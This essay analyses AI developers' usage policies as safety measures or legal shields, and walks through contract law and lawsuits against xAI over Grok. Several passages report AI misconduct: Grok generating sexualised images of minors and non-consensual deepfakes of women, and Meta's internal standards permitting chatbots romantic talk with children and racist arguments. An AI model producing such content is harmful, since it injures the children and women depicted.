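# Usage policies of AI developers: safety measure or legal shield?

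## What a usage policy is and the two purposes it can serve

A usage policy is a developer's set of binding rules on what people may do with its product. Many companies call it an acceptable-use policy. Schools, public libraries and website operators wrote such rules long before AI companies existed, and most large AI developers now publish them. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compares the policies of 30 developers. They typically forbid fraud, malware, harassment and the promotion of self-harm. A user who breaks a rule can lose their account.

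The rules attract the most attention when somebody breaks one, a person is hurt, and the company answers the resulting lawsuit by pointing to the rule. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, did this in 2025 when the family of a teenager who had killed himself sued it, as PC Gamer reported in *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. The rule in such a case can be seen as a precaution that failed, or as a paragraph that lawyers drafted to prepare for a lawsuit. Which view is right depends largely on what the company did with the rule before it had to cite it in court.

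### One forbidden use, several documents

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot for methods of self-harm. Several documents bear on that request, and people often confuse them.

The usage policy applies to the person asking. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbids people to use the company's services to promote or facilitate suicide or self-harm. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers the chatbot Claude, also lists soliciting methods of suicide or self-harm as a breach in itself. On that wording, a person in despair who asks for a method has broken the rules, whatever the chatbot replies.

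The terms of service are the whole contract between company and user, covering payment, ownership and disputes as well as conduct. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to follow its usage policy, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) expressly make its usage policy part of the contract. CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, describes usage policies as fuzzier and less enforceable than terms and conditions. That is a fair comment on how companies word them, but when a policy is part of the contract, a user who breaks it is in breach of contract.

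A model behaviour policy, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, sets out what the model should do. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) instructs the model not to encourage or enable self-harm, and gives a sample reply in which the model declines, expresses concern and offers a crisis line number. The model should respond in the same way to hints, such as when a user who has lost a job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI concedes that the models in use do not fully match the document, which it describes as a target that is usually up to three months ahead of what its models do.

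The rules for an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's servers, usually come in a model licence, the document that gives permission to use the files. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires users to follow a separate *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, in which they promise not to use the model for the listed purposes or allow others to. Someone who runs Llama 4 on a laptop and asks it about self-harm sends nothing to Meta. Some open-weight models have licences without such conditions. Meta released the newer Muse Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence in August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), and Klyman counts Apache 2.0 among the licences without use restrictions.

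A safeguard is a control such as a refusal trained into the model, a filter, an age check or an account ban. It works whether or not the user has read the usage policy. For example, Carrier Management (2025) reported that OpenAI has introduced parental controls that can alert a parent when ChatGPT detects signs of distress in a teenager. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* also describes steering the model to take extra care over self-harm with users who give their age as under 18. Anthropic explicitly distinguishes safeguards from rules. Its systems may block an answer in real time, but a block does not by itself mean that the user broke the usage policy. A user can also break a rule without triggering a safeguard.

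### Precaution or shield

Anthropic says its rules are meant to keep its products from creating or contributing to real-world harm, and they could plausibly do that. They can help even before a model is released, because developers have to decide what to remove from the training data and which requests the model should refuse, and a list of forbidden uses gives engineers something to work from. Klyman quotes OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in which the company described removing some content that violated its usage policies, such as certain erotica, and then training the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice. Anthropic used its own policy as the standard when it tested whether Claude 3 was refusing harmless requests.

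After release, the policy gives moderators a standard for deciding whom to warn or ban, and it gives a banned user something to argue about on appeal. It may also deter misuse. In a post titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman argues that most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule even if nobody enforces it. The effect is probably strongest among businesses, whose lawyers dislike risk. In a later paper of the same name, Klyman doubts that usage policies fundamentally change what the average individual does.

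Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A match between the rules and the training shows that a developer worked from a common list of harms, but publishing that list to users may not have caused the training. OpenAI could teach ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests without having a usage policy. Bans also depend on the policy less than one might expect, because OpenAI's terms of service allow it to suspend anyone whose use could cause risk or harm to others, even if that person broke no rule in the policy.

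The less charitable account is that these policies serve as a legal shield. Newman and Sawicki (2026) observe in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that users seldom read or understand the terms, yet companies can use them to shift legal risks and costs and to eliminate entire grounds for suing. Equitable Growth's summary of that work, *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework*, describes one-sided terms as potential liability shields. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit (2026) examined six AI services from the position of an EU consumer and found that all six companies disclaimed any assurance about quality, availability or appropriateness, even to paying customers. According to *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), GitHub makes users of its Copilot coding assistant fully responsible for checking that its suggestions break no law and infringe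 nobody's rights, and the company behind the Cursor code editor requires users to defend it against claims arising from their unauthorised use.

Klyman applies the argument to usage policies, calling them a way to shift responsibility and liability from the developer to the user. This shift seems hardest to defend in cases of self-harm. A company can reasonably hold a user responsible for maliciously spreading material that glorifies suicide. Holding a vulnerable person responsible for asking a chatbot for help in self-harming is much harder to justify, because the rule ought to protect the person who broke it.

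But critics can overstate this account too, because most of the legal protection is elsewhere in the contract. OpenAI provides its services "as is", puts the use of outputs at the user's sole risk and sends most disputes to private arbitration instead of a court. It also caps its total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous twelve months. All of these terms would still apply if the company deleted its usage policy. The usage policy adds an argument about fault, that the user did something the company had forbidden. OpenAI can still make this argument if it has neglected to enforce the policy, because under the same terms, failing to enforce a provision does not waive its right to enforce it later.

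A usage policy can be both a safety measure and a legal shield. OpenAI is fairly open about having mixed aims, at least for its Model Spec, where it lists preventing serious harm alongside maintaining its "license to operate". Outsiders can rarely establish a company's motives, and knowing them would not settle much, because a rule written to protect the company can still protect someone else if a moderator acts on it. It is more useful to ask what effect each rule has, since the rules in a single policy differ widely.

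OpenAI, for example, bans child sexual abuse material and commits to reporting apparent cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. It also bans academic dishonesty but makes no comparable commitment. OpenAI acknowledges that training the model is of limited use against spam and scams, because the breach lies in what people do with a text after the model has written it, and relies mainly on measures elsewhere in its systems. Enforcement can also change. Until November 2022, OpenAI required outside developers to register the applications they built on its models. It then dropped the requirement and turned to automated and manual monitoring for violations.

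### The legal ideas

Most of the lawsuits are American, and a handful of ideas from American law determine how much a usage policy is worth in them.

A contract consists of promises that a court will enforce between the parties who made them. A user who validly accepts the terms of service promises to follow the usage policy. Breaking that promise gives the company grounds to end the service and perhaps to claim damages. The same contract may also restrict what the user can claim from the company and where. Consumer law overrides some of these restrictions, which is why companies state that they apply only as far as the law permits. The contract usually does not bind other people whom the user injures, because they have not agreed to it.

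A negligence claim doesn't require a contract. The injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, fell short of it and thereby caused the harm, and whether the defendant could have foreseen what happened is often important. In most US states, a court reduces the award by the claimant's share of the fault, sometimes to nothing if that share is large, and in a few states any fault by the claimant defeats the claim. A user's breach of the usage policy therefore helps the developer, as evidence that the user was at fault. But the policy also makes the developer's defense harder, because a company that has banned self-harm in writing will struggle to argue that it never expected anyone to attempt it.

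Under product liability law, a maker can be liable, in many cases without proof of carelessness, for a product with a manufacturing flaw, an unreasonably dangerous design or inadequate warnings. The maker may raise the misuse defence, arguing that it is not liable, or is less liable, because the user used the product improperly. That defence is generally weak against foreseeable misuse, which is improper use that the maker could reasonably expect, such as standing on a chair. The maker may have to design against such use. A usage policy works somewhat like a warning label, and American courts often hold that a warning does not excuse a design that the maker could reasonably have made safer. They have not settled how far chatbots count as products.

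Secondary liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed. Suppose a user gets a model to write ransomware and locks a hospital out of its records. The user is the main wrongdoer, but the hospital may also sue the developer for its part in the attack. The tests for secondary liability vary by field of law, but most depend on what the company knew, intended or could control. A published ban on such use is some evidence that the developer did not intend the attack. The ban would be much weaker evidence if the developer's monitoring had flagged the user a month earlier.

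Section 230 is a 1996 US statute that protects online services from most liability for content provided by others. If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the person who wrote the post but generally not Facebook. Congress passed it partly in response to a 1995 New York ruling that treated Prodigy, an early online service, as the publisher of its users' posts because it moderated them. Under Section 230, a service can write rules, enforce them inconsistently and keep its protection. The protection does not cover federal criminal law, intellectual property claims or, since 2018, certain claims about sex trafficking. It also does not cover content that the service helped to create.

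### Why AI differs from social networks and packaged software

Users write the posts on a social network, but OpenAI's model writes ChatGPT's answers to users' questions, so any harmful words in an answer come from the product. Section 230 therefore fits ChatGPT poorly, and the usage rules cover something different. Klyman points out that rules for non-generative technologies govern what users put in, while AI developers restrict what users may get out, and suggests the 3D printer as one of the closest analogies. Some public libraries forbid people to print untraceable guns on their 3D printers.

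By contrast, developers' contracts lean towards treating the answer as if the user had written it. OpenAI defines "Content" as both the user's input and the model's output, and makes the user responsible for all of it. *Private ordering, generative AI and the platformisation paradigm*, which reports a pilot study of AI companies' terms from early 2023, found providers trying to position themselves as neutral intermediaries, much as search engines and social networks do. A contract can settle ownership of an answer between OpenAI and its user, but it cannot change the fact that OpenAI's model generated the answer.

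A company that sold a word processor on a disc did not know what its customers typed, and nobody expected it to. A developer that runs its own model processes every request on servers it controls or rents, and can usually inspect what passes through. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell users that they monitor for violations. Such a developer can enforce its rules, and will find it harder to plead ignorance when it does not. But Klyman warns that enforcement often means watching users' conversations closely, with a risk of privacy breaches if the company protects the data badly. The developer of an open-weight model, like the company that sold discs, has few ways of seeing what people do with its product. It has to rely on the licence and on any refusals it trained into the model before release, which users may be able to remove.

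## How usage rules are written in AI, social media and software

In a survey of policies in April 2024, Klyman found that developers that offered their main models for download ("open-weight" developers) banned 24.5 kinds of use on average, against 20 for developers that kept their models on their own servers. Open-weight developers had slightly longer lists even though they could not watch their users. Klyman suggests that a long list may be less of a burden to a company that cannot enforce it against individuals anyway. That would fit the view of usage policies as legal shields, but the difference is small next to the variation within each group, and Klyman offers other explanations as well. Open-weight developers often adopt standard licences with a ready-made list of restrictions, and the average leaves out the many developers with no usage policy.

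### Thirty policies in 2024

To make the policies comparable, Klyman read each one line by line and listed every distinct kind of forbidden use, 127 in all. Klyman then recorded which of the 127 each developer named in nearly identical words. Misinformation and harassment appeared most often, in 26 policies each, followed by privacy violations, discrimination and child abuse, in 21 each. Only nine developers named political content, eight medical advice, seven weapons and four plagiarism. Four named eating disorders; OpenAI and Anthropic did not, though both cover the subject now. Anthropic forbade the most uses, 69, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which makes the Falcon models, forbade the fewest, six.

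More developers explicitly ban misinformation than child sexual abuse material, which Klyman takes as a sign that some respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. The counts don't really support this, because all 30 developers forbade illegal content. Child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, so a company that didn't list it had still banned it. Much misinformation is legal, so a company that wants to ban it has to name it. For the same reason, a policy that lists few prohibited uses isn't necessarily lenient.

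In an earlier post, Klyman reports figures from a 2023 Stanford index of ten leading developers. All ten published the uses they forbid, but only three disclosed how they enforced these bans, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2025 and again in 2026. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a new section on hacking and malware, because its models could increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. The company also ended a blanket ban on lobbying and campaign material, after users complained that it hindered policy research and civic education. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its remaining, narrower ban on targeting individual voters in November 2026. OpenAI still forbids political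 campaigning and lobbying.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest changes as clarifications, and some clearly are. For example, a new section on fake accounts and fabricated news sites largely gathers rules from four older sections. Anthropic added it after finding that state media and commercial firms were using Claude to run such networks. But Rijo, who compared the old and new texts, noticed a change in the enforcement clause that affects every user. Anthropic used to reserve the right to suspend people if it learned that they had broken the rules, but now it only has to suspect that they may have. It also added a warning and a limit on use as milder responses.

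The new wording is worse for users who are wrongly suspected, but probably better for people whom a real offender might hurt, since Anthropic does not have to wait for proof before acting. It may also weaken Anthropic's position in court, because a company that claims the right to act on suspicion will find it harder to explain why it suspected someone and did nothing.

OpenAI's changelog goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that developers could not use its models to build tweet generators. Its rules on military use have changed considerably. In January 2024, as Klyman notes, OpenAI reportedly deleted a line forbidding "military and warfare" uses, to make partnerships with armed forces easier. Under the policy of November 2026, OpenAI allows national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses that it has reviewed and approved, and it can grant selected partners exceptions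 to other rules. Anthropic may also tailor its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers. Readers of the public policy therefore cannot tell which rules apply to some of the most powerful users.

OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) clarifies the company's ban on using its models to train substitutes for them. OpenAI justifies the ban on safety grounds, saying that a copied model could have the original's capabilities without its safeguards. That concern is reasonable, but the rule also protects OpenAI from competitors. Such rules were already common in 2024, when 22 of the 30 developers Klyman studied forbade either training other models on their outputs or building a competing service.

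Google has hardly changed its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which was still current in August 2026, 20 months after its last revision. Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that a rewrite had introduced no new policies and had not changed enforcement. It put newer restrictions in its general terms instead. Varghese reported in *New Google update* that from July 2026 these terms forbid jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) except in authorised testing. A user who reads only the generative AI policy will therefore miss some of the AI rules.

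xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has the loosest style of the five. The text of its Grok 2 licence, as xAI published it, sums up the usage policy in headings such as complying with the law, not harming people or property, and respecting the guardrails. The current policy, which SpaceXSI (2026) issued under the company's new name, opens in the same words as the version from xAI (2025), apart from the name. Between those two versions came a scandal. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) described Grok as apparently violating its own usage policy by producing sexualised images of minors. Strictly speaking, the users broke the policy: xAI had forbidden them to sexualise children, and its model did so when they asked.

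### Community standards, software licences and cloud rules

Social networks write rules about what other people will see. Facebook's standards on self-harm, for example, forbid posts that encourage it but allow people to describe their own struggles, partly so that friends can offer support. This approach misses some of the harm that AI can do, such as harm to a child who appears in a synthetic image but may never have used the network. X, which has Grok built in, reworded its UK rules around "content harmful to children". Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* points out that most of the changes protect children from seeing sensitive material, while the complaints about Grok concerned synthetic images of children.

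Software companies had a different worry, that their products would fail somewhere dangerous. In the 1990s, Sun Microsystems warned in its licences for the Java programming language that the software was not designed for running nuclear facilities or controlling air traffic, and made licensees promise not to use it there. Sun did not inspect reactors, but the clause gave engineers accurate information about the software and gave Sun a defence if one of them ignored it. Similar wording became so common that Amazon joked about it in its 2016 terms for a free game engine, which barred use in safety-critical systems, including nuclear facilities, unless a virus started turning people into zombies.

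Google Cloud's standard contract, for businesses that rent its computers, has long restricted "high risk activities", such as operating nuclear facilities, air traffic control and life support. Meta's policy for Llama 4 forbids use in nuclear industries, in the same line as warfare and espionage. AI developers often put a ban on nuclear weapons, which addresses malicious use, in the same list as a ban on use in the nuclear industry, which mainly addresses unreliability.

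Anthropic's new rules for machinery address the same concern more usefully. Where Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, Anthropic requires that a qualified person can stop the equipment at any time, that the equipment stops or holds a safe state if the connection drops, and that something other than the model enforces limits on speed, force or dose. An engineer could build to these requirements. The customer still has to do the work, but following these rules will make the machine safer, which following the Java clause would not.

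Cloud companies' usage policies are the closest to AI policies in legal form. A since-replaced version of Google Cloud's policy (Google Cloud, 2026) had customers agree to refrain from the listed uses and "not to allow third parties" to engage in them. A business that builds a product on the service must therefore control its own users too. AI developers have copied this arrangement and greatly extended the list of forbidden subjects. Traditional cloud rules deal mostly with crime, hacking and spam, and seldom cover academic dishonesty or erotic fiction. The arrangement causes problems when one cloud company sells many developers' models. In Klyman's survey, Anthropic's policy agreed with those of six other developers available through Amazon's cloud on fewer than 60% of the 127 categories. Amazon would have had to enforce several quite different policies, and Klyman found little evidence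 that cloud companies had built the tools to do so.

### "You must" and "we will"

Nearly all the obligations in these documents fall on the user. Google makes no promises in its AI policy, and the only decision it says it makes is whether to allow exceptions, for example for art or science. Other companies write more about their own conduct, and how much they commit to depends on the verbs they use.

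Anthropic says it "may" warn, limit or suspend a user it suspects of breaking its rules, which leaves it free to do nothing. The word "will" commits a company to act, as when Anthropic says it will report to the authorities child sexual abuse material and cases where a child may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse. Part of that promise restates the law, since American providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it. OpenAI often uses the simple present tense, as when it writes that it monitors and enforces its policies with clear review processes. A reader will probably take this as a commitment, but OpenAI does not specify how much it monitors or how quickly it responds.

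Appeals are the most concrete protection users get. OpenAI lets users appeal enforcement and promises to "work to make things right" if it made a mistake. Google says in a help page also titled *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it will notify users of confirmed violations and that they can appeal account restrictions. These commitments protect people from unfair bans but do little for someone harmed by another user, and neither policy promises that person a reply.

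Companies can also limit their own powers, usually under pressure. On the same help page, Google warns that repeated violations may lead it to restrict a user's Google account, which for many people includes their email. In late November 2026, a developer's suspension in connection with Antigravity, Google's coding tool, went viral. Sharma (2026) reports in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* that Google then changed the tool's terms and promised that users who broke its rules would lose only their access to the tool.

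### The clauses that travel with the rules

If a start-up builds a homework helper on another company's model and the helper gives a child dangerous advice, several clauses outside the usage policy determine who pays.

A warranty disclaimer limits what the developer promises about its product. American sales law generally implies a promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose unless the seller disclaims it, which is why contracts offer products "as is". Under its business terms, xAI offers test versions of its products on that basis and at the customer's own risk. Such a clause means the start-up will struggle to argue that the model was less reliable than it had a right to expect. If the start-up has a good claim on some other ground, a liability cap limits how much it can recover. The $100 minimum in OpenAI's consumer terms is part of such a cap, and business contracts commonly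 base the cap on recent fees. Neither the disclaimer nor the cap normally binds the child's family.

An indemnity clause covers that gap by making the start-up pay the developer's losses if the family sues the developer. Klyman quotes the one in Meta's Llama licences, under which the licensee must cover any third party's claim "arising out of or related to" its use or distribution of the model. Meta did not limit this to licensees who break the usage policy, so a start-up that followed every rule could still owe Meta money. Google's general terms also contain an indemnity, which extends to fines and legal fees according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, though earlier versions required it only of businesses and organisations. An indemnity's practical value depends on whether the customer can pay, so Meta would get more protection from a large company's indemnity than from a bankrupt start-up's.

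In their pilot study of contracts from early 2023, Lilian Edwards and co-authors examined how such terms divide the risk and found that AI providers presented themselves as neutral platforms. Most providers gave users ownership of the model's output, but also left them with the risk that it infringed someone else's copyright. Giving users ownership also helps the provider, because it supports the claim that the output is the user's responsibility. Edwards and co-authors object that these companies want to be treated as platforms without the duties that lawmakers increasingly impose on platforms.

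Competition for business customers has since led developers to take back some of the copyright risk. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to defend certain paying customers against copyright claims over their models' output. Microsoft's promise applied only if customers used the filters built into its products and did not try to produce infringing material. This gives customers a financial reason to leave the safeguards on, which a prohibition alone does not. A similar promise for other harms, covering customers who had followed the safety requirements, might improve compliance more than adding prohibitions would. But developers can estimate copyright losses more easily than the cost of a death, and the 2023 promises did not cover personal injury.

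### One ban as a filter, a suspension and a defence

In bans on self-harm, the same few words can serve very different purposes. Google forbids generating or distributing content that "facilitates self-harm". OpenAI forbids "promotion or facilitation" of it, wording it also used in October 2025. Anthropic goes into more detail, also banning glamorisation and requests for methods or ways to hide self-harm from others.

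A filter needs different categories from a rule that assigns blame. A question about how many of a certain tablet would be dangerous could come from a worried parent, a nurse, a novelist or someone planning to take them. A filter has to classify the question immediately, usually without information about who is asking, and the word "facilitates" is little help. OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier that it provides to developers, uses finer categories. It separates material that promotes or depicts self-harm from instructions for it, and both from people's statements that they intend to hurt themselves. Those statements need the most urgent response, but they don't obviously breach OpenAI's policy.

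Anthropic's wording makes it easy to identify a violation, since one request for a suicide method is enough. Deciding whether to suspend the user is harder, because the moderator has to judge a person, probably from a longer history. Someone generating hundreds of pages to glorify suicide should lose the account. Someone in despair may be better served by a model that declines, offers a crisis line and keeps talking, and a suspension could send that person to a product with weaker safeguards. The rule covers both users and gives no guidance on how to treat them differently.

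A lawyer preparing a defence has the easiest job, needing only the wording, proof that the user accepted it and a copy of the conversation to make the argument. Anthropic's version would be the most useful, because the request itself is the breach. Under Google's version, the user's lawyer could answer that the model generated the content that facilitated self-harm. OpenAI's version leaves room for a similar dispute about who facilitated what. Precise wording therefore helps both the moderator and the defence, and readers cannot tell from the text alone which of them the company had in mind. Until someone sues, however, the defence requires almost nothing, while the filter and the suspension require staff, categories and continuing expense.

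### The rules that users do not see

Filters and training need far more detail than a usage policy contains, and companies keep much of that detail in internal guidelines. Social networks had such guidelines before AI companies did. In 2017 the *Guardian* published leaked rules that Facebook's moderators used, and the following year Facebook published its internal enforcement guidelines.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, did not do the same for its chatbots. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. It allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to describe a child's attractiveness, but not to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. It also allowed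 them to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

The document stated that its examples were not necessarily ideal or even preferable responses. They marked the outer limit of what Meta would tolerate and do not show how often its chatbots behaved that way, but a safety rule is supposed to set such a limit. At the time, Meta's public policy for Llama forbade users to exploit children sexually. The two documents did not formally conflict, since the Llama policy governed users and the other document governed the model, so nobody could have discovered the rules for the model by reading the policy for users.

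Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about flirting with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised version.

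## When the terms bind a user, and whom they do not reach

A published rule becomes part of a user's contract only after the user agrees to it. Because very few people read online terms, American courts don't require proof that the user knew what was in them.

### From a ticked box to mere browsing

According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, California courts recognise four types of online contract, which differ in how the user agrees. In a clickwrap, the user ticks a box or presses a button marked "I agree". In a scrollwrap, the user must also scroll through the text first. Courts routinely enforce both. In a browsewrap, the company links to its terms somewhere on the site and treats anyone who uses the site as having accepted them. Courts usually reject this if the user did not know about the terms. In a sign-in wrap, which falls in between, the company displays a notice that users accept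 the linked terms by signing up or continuing, but gives them no box to tick.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has a two-part test for whether terms bind a user who did not actually know about them. The company must have given reasonably conspicuous notice, and the user must have taken some action that unambiguously showed agreement. To judge the notice, courts look at the page's design and the kind of transaction, because a person who opens an account for regular use has more reason to expect terms than someone making a single purchase.

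Terms can fail to bind users even when they have ticked a box. In August 2026 another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, refused to enforce an arbitration clause against tenants who had ticked a box when they paid their rent online. Goldman explains in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* that the company had reserved the right to change its terms at any time, and each new version bound tenants as soon as they visited the site, before they could find out about it. Two of the three judges, applying Maryland law, held that the company's promise to arbitrate was illusory because the company could escape it at will. AI developers often revise their terms, so they have good reason to tell users before a change takes effect.

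### The two screens in Skaggs v. X.AI

Austin Skaggs, a Californian, created an account with xAI's chatbot Grok in September 2025. In May 2026 he sued xAI on behalf of American users, alleging that it had disclosed their private queries to third parties. A week later xAI asked the federal court in San Jose to move the case to Texas, where its terms of service required users to sue. Skaggs argued that he had never received notice of this requirement, not that it was unfair. Judge Beth Labson Freeman agreed and refused the transfer on 13 August, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

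xAI's sign-up screen had a black background and a large white heading, "Create your account". Four buttons below the heading let users sign up with X, email, Apple or Google. The line "Already have an account? Sign in" appeared under the last button, followed by a gap. At the very bottom, xAI had written in grey "By continuing, you agree to xAI's Terms of Service and Privacy Policy", with the names of the two documents in white, underlined and linked.

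xAI called this a prominent banner directly beneath every sign-up button. Freeman instead considered how a new user would go through the page. That user picks one button and has no further interest in the other three. Even someone who picks the lowest button next comes to a line for people who already have accounts, and would probably stop reading there. The colours did not help. The white links stood out against the black background but hardly at all against the light grey words beside them, and since the heading was white too, the colour did not mark anything as a link. The only bright object on the screen was Google's logo, which was likely to draw attention away from the notice.

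xAI also argued that Skaggs had accepted the terms again whenever he typed a question, because the chat screen carried the notice "By messaging Grok, you agree to our Terms and Privacy Policy". Skaggs called this a browsewrap. Freeman disagreed, since a visitor who sends no message agrees to nothing, and treated it as a second sign-in wrap. But the box for typing questions was in the top third of the page and the notice was at the bottom, with nothing in between to make anyone look down. xAI had told the court that the notice was directly beneath the box, which Freeman called "patently untrue". The links on this screen were not even underlined.

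The kind of transaction favoured xAI. Skaggs had opened an account when he did not need one and had repeatedly asked Grok about his health and finances, so he should have expected some terms to apply. Freeman held that this expectation could not make up for a notice that was easy to miss.

xAI could have avoided the problem cheaply. Rob Freund, a lawyer who advises brands, suggested moving the notice up the page, enlarging it and giving the links a different colour, and pointed out that a compulsory tick box would have made the whole argument about design unnecessary. Goldman, a law professor, would have put the notice above the buttons or, better, required a second click. Freeman declined to endorse any template, because small differences in design can decide these cases. In one that X won in November 2025, for example, the links were blue and sat between the buttons. The plaintiff there,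 as Goldman (2025), in *Twitter’s TOS Formation Upheld*, recounts, was a father without a lawyer who was suing over a post about his young daughter.

xAI had every opportunity to ask for clear agreement to its terms, which was one of the easiest ways to strengthen them if it meant them to be a legal shield. The reasoning in *Skaggs* can still look fussy, because a man who discussed his health with a chatbot for months almost certainly knew it had terms, and a blue link would not have made him read them. But some businesses resist tick boxes because an extra step may lose them customers, and Freund argues that they cannot then expect the legal benefits of one.

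Ten weeks later, a second judge in the same district reached a similar conclusion. Devin Rose opened a free Grok account in March 2025 and later paid $30 for a month of SuperGrok. Rose alleges that the subscription renewed without clear warning and that xAI charged the same amount for three more months. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026), Judge Noël Wise refused on 22 October to send the case to arbitration because the notice on the sign-up page was not reasonably conspicuous. Neither ruling binds other judges or decides whether xAI did anything wrong. Goldman expects xAI to appeal the *Skaggs* ruling.

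### St. Clair in New York, xAI in Texas

Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, fared worse than Skaggs. She sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026, alleging that Grok had altered real photos of her, some from her childhood, to show her naked or in sexual situations. She had asked publicly and privately for the images to be removed, but says xAI failed to take them down, according to *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). Within days a federal judge denied her emergency relief and asked why the case should not go to Texas, according to *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (Mealey's, 2026).

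xAI also sued her in Texas. It did not accuse her of misusing Grok. The breach it alleged was that she had sued in New York when the terms required her to sue in Texas. St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that the countersuit was ridiculous, because her case was about images created of her without her consent and not about her own use of the platform.

That distinction makes moral sense, but the court in New York still enforced the Texas clause on 23 June, so her case did not stay there. St. Clair had conceded that she saw the terms, and Freeman later distinguished her case from Skaggs's on that basis. The position and colour of the link matter much less once a person admits to seeing the terms.

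St. Clair then petitioned the federal appeals court in New York to intervene. In July the trial judge refused to delay the transfer while that petition was pending, finding that she had not shown it was likely to succeed (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026). In April she had asked Judge Reed O'Connor to dismiss xAI's suit in Texas, calling it "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's docket page for *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*. On 10 August xAI urged the court to let the suit continue (Law360, *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*).

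xAI can reasonably argue that a promise about where to sue is worth little if people can break it at no cost. But the usual remedy is to have the case moved, and xAI obtained that in New York. A separate lawsuit adds the possibility of damages, and it also makes a woman who complained of sexual deepfakes defend a second case. Other people may hesitate to complain if they could face the same.

In July 2026 xAI made a more conventional use of its rules when it sued a user over child sexual abuse material. Police had already arrested the user. The suit relied heavily on the usage policy as well as the terms of service. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* treats it as an attempt to deflect blame for a problem that others were already suing xAI over. It may be, but the suit is at least against the person the rule was meant to restrain.

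### Does clicking "Got it" mean agreeing?

A proposed class action over Grok's deepfakes raised a harder question about people who joined X long before it had a chatbot. The original complaint, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), alleges that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images to X in nine days, and cites a *New York Times* estimate that at least 1.8 million of them were probably sexualised images of women. By September the case had four plaintiffs, three of whom used X and say that Grok altered photos they had posted of themselves.

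xAI wanted this case in Texas too. It argued that the three X users had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice about updated terms and had kept using their accounts, which the terms treat as consent. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and had not specified which plaintiff saw which. Some of the revised terms dated from after the lawsuit began. One plaintiff had joined in March 2009, when the terms contained no clause binding users to later versions.

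"Got it" ordinarily means that a person has received a message, and a user may click it only to clear the screen. X could have labelled the button "I agree". But a user who dismisses two notices about new terms has had more warning than Skaggs got, and xAI could cite three judges in the same district who had enforced X's clause. One of them relied partly on a banner that X had displayed for a month. Goldman told KQED that courts are inconsistent about updated terms.

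On 28 September, Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to pause or transfer the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The refusal does not necessarily mean that "Got it" never binds anyone, because a judge can keep a case for other reasons. In this case, the fourth plaintiff was not alleged to have an X account.

The choice of Texas is controversial. Since November 2024, X has directed users to courts in northern Texas, in a district that does not include its headquarters. Goldman calls this a form of judge shopping. Judge O'Connor, who has handled several of Musk's cases there, has owned Tesla stock. How courts should treat a clause drafted to reach sympathetic judges is an open question, and Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* reported no known case that had answered it.

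### Children and people who never signed up

In most American states a person under 18 can make a contract but can disown it before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. In California the heirs of a child who dies can also disown the contract, which matters when parents sue over a teenager's suicide. Requiring users to confirm that they are adults does not fully protect the company, because the confirmation is usually part of the contract that the child can disown. Some states make an exception for children who lie about their age.

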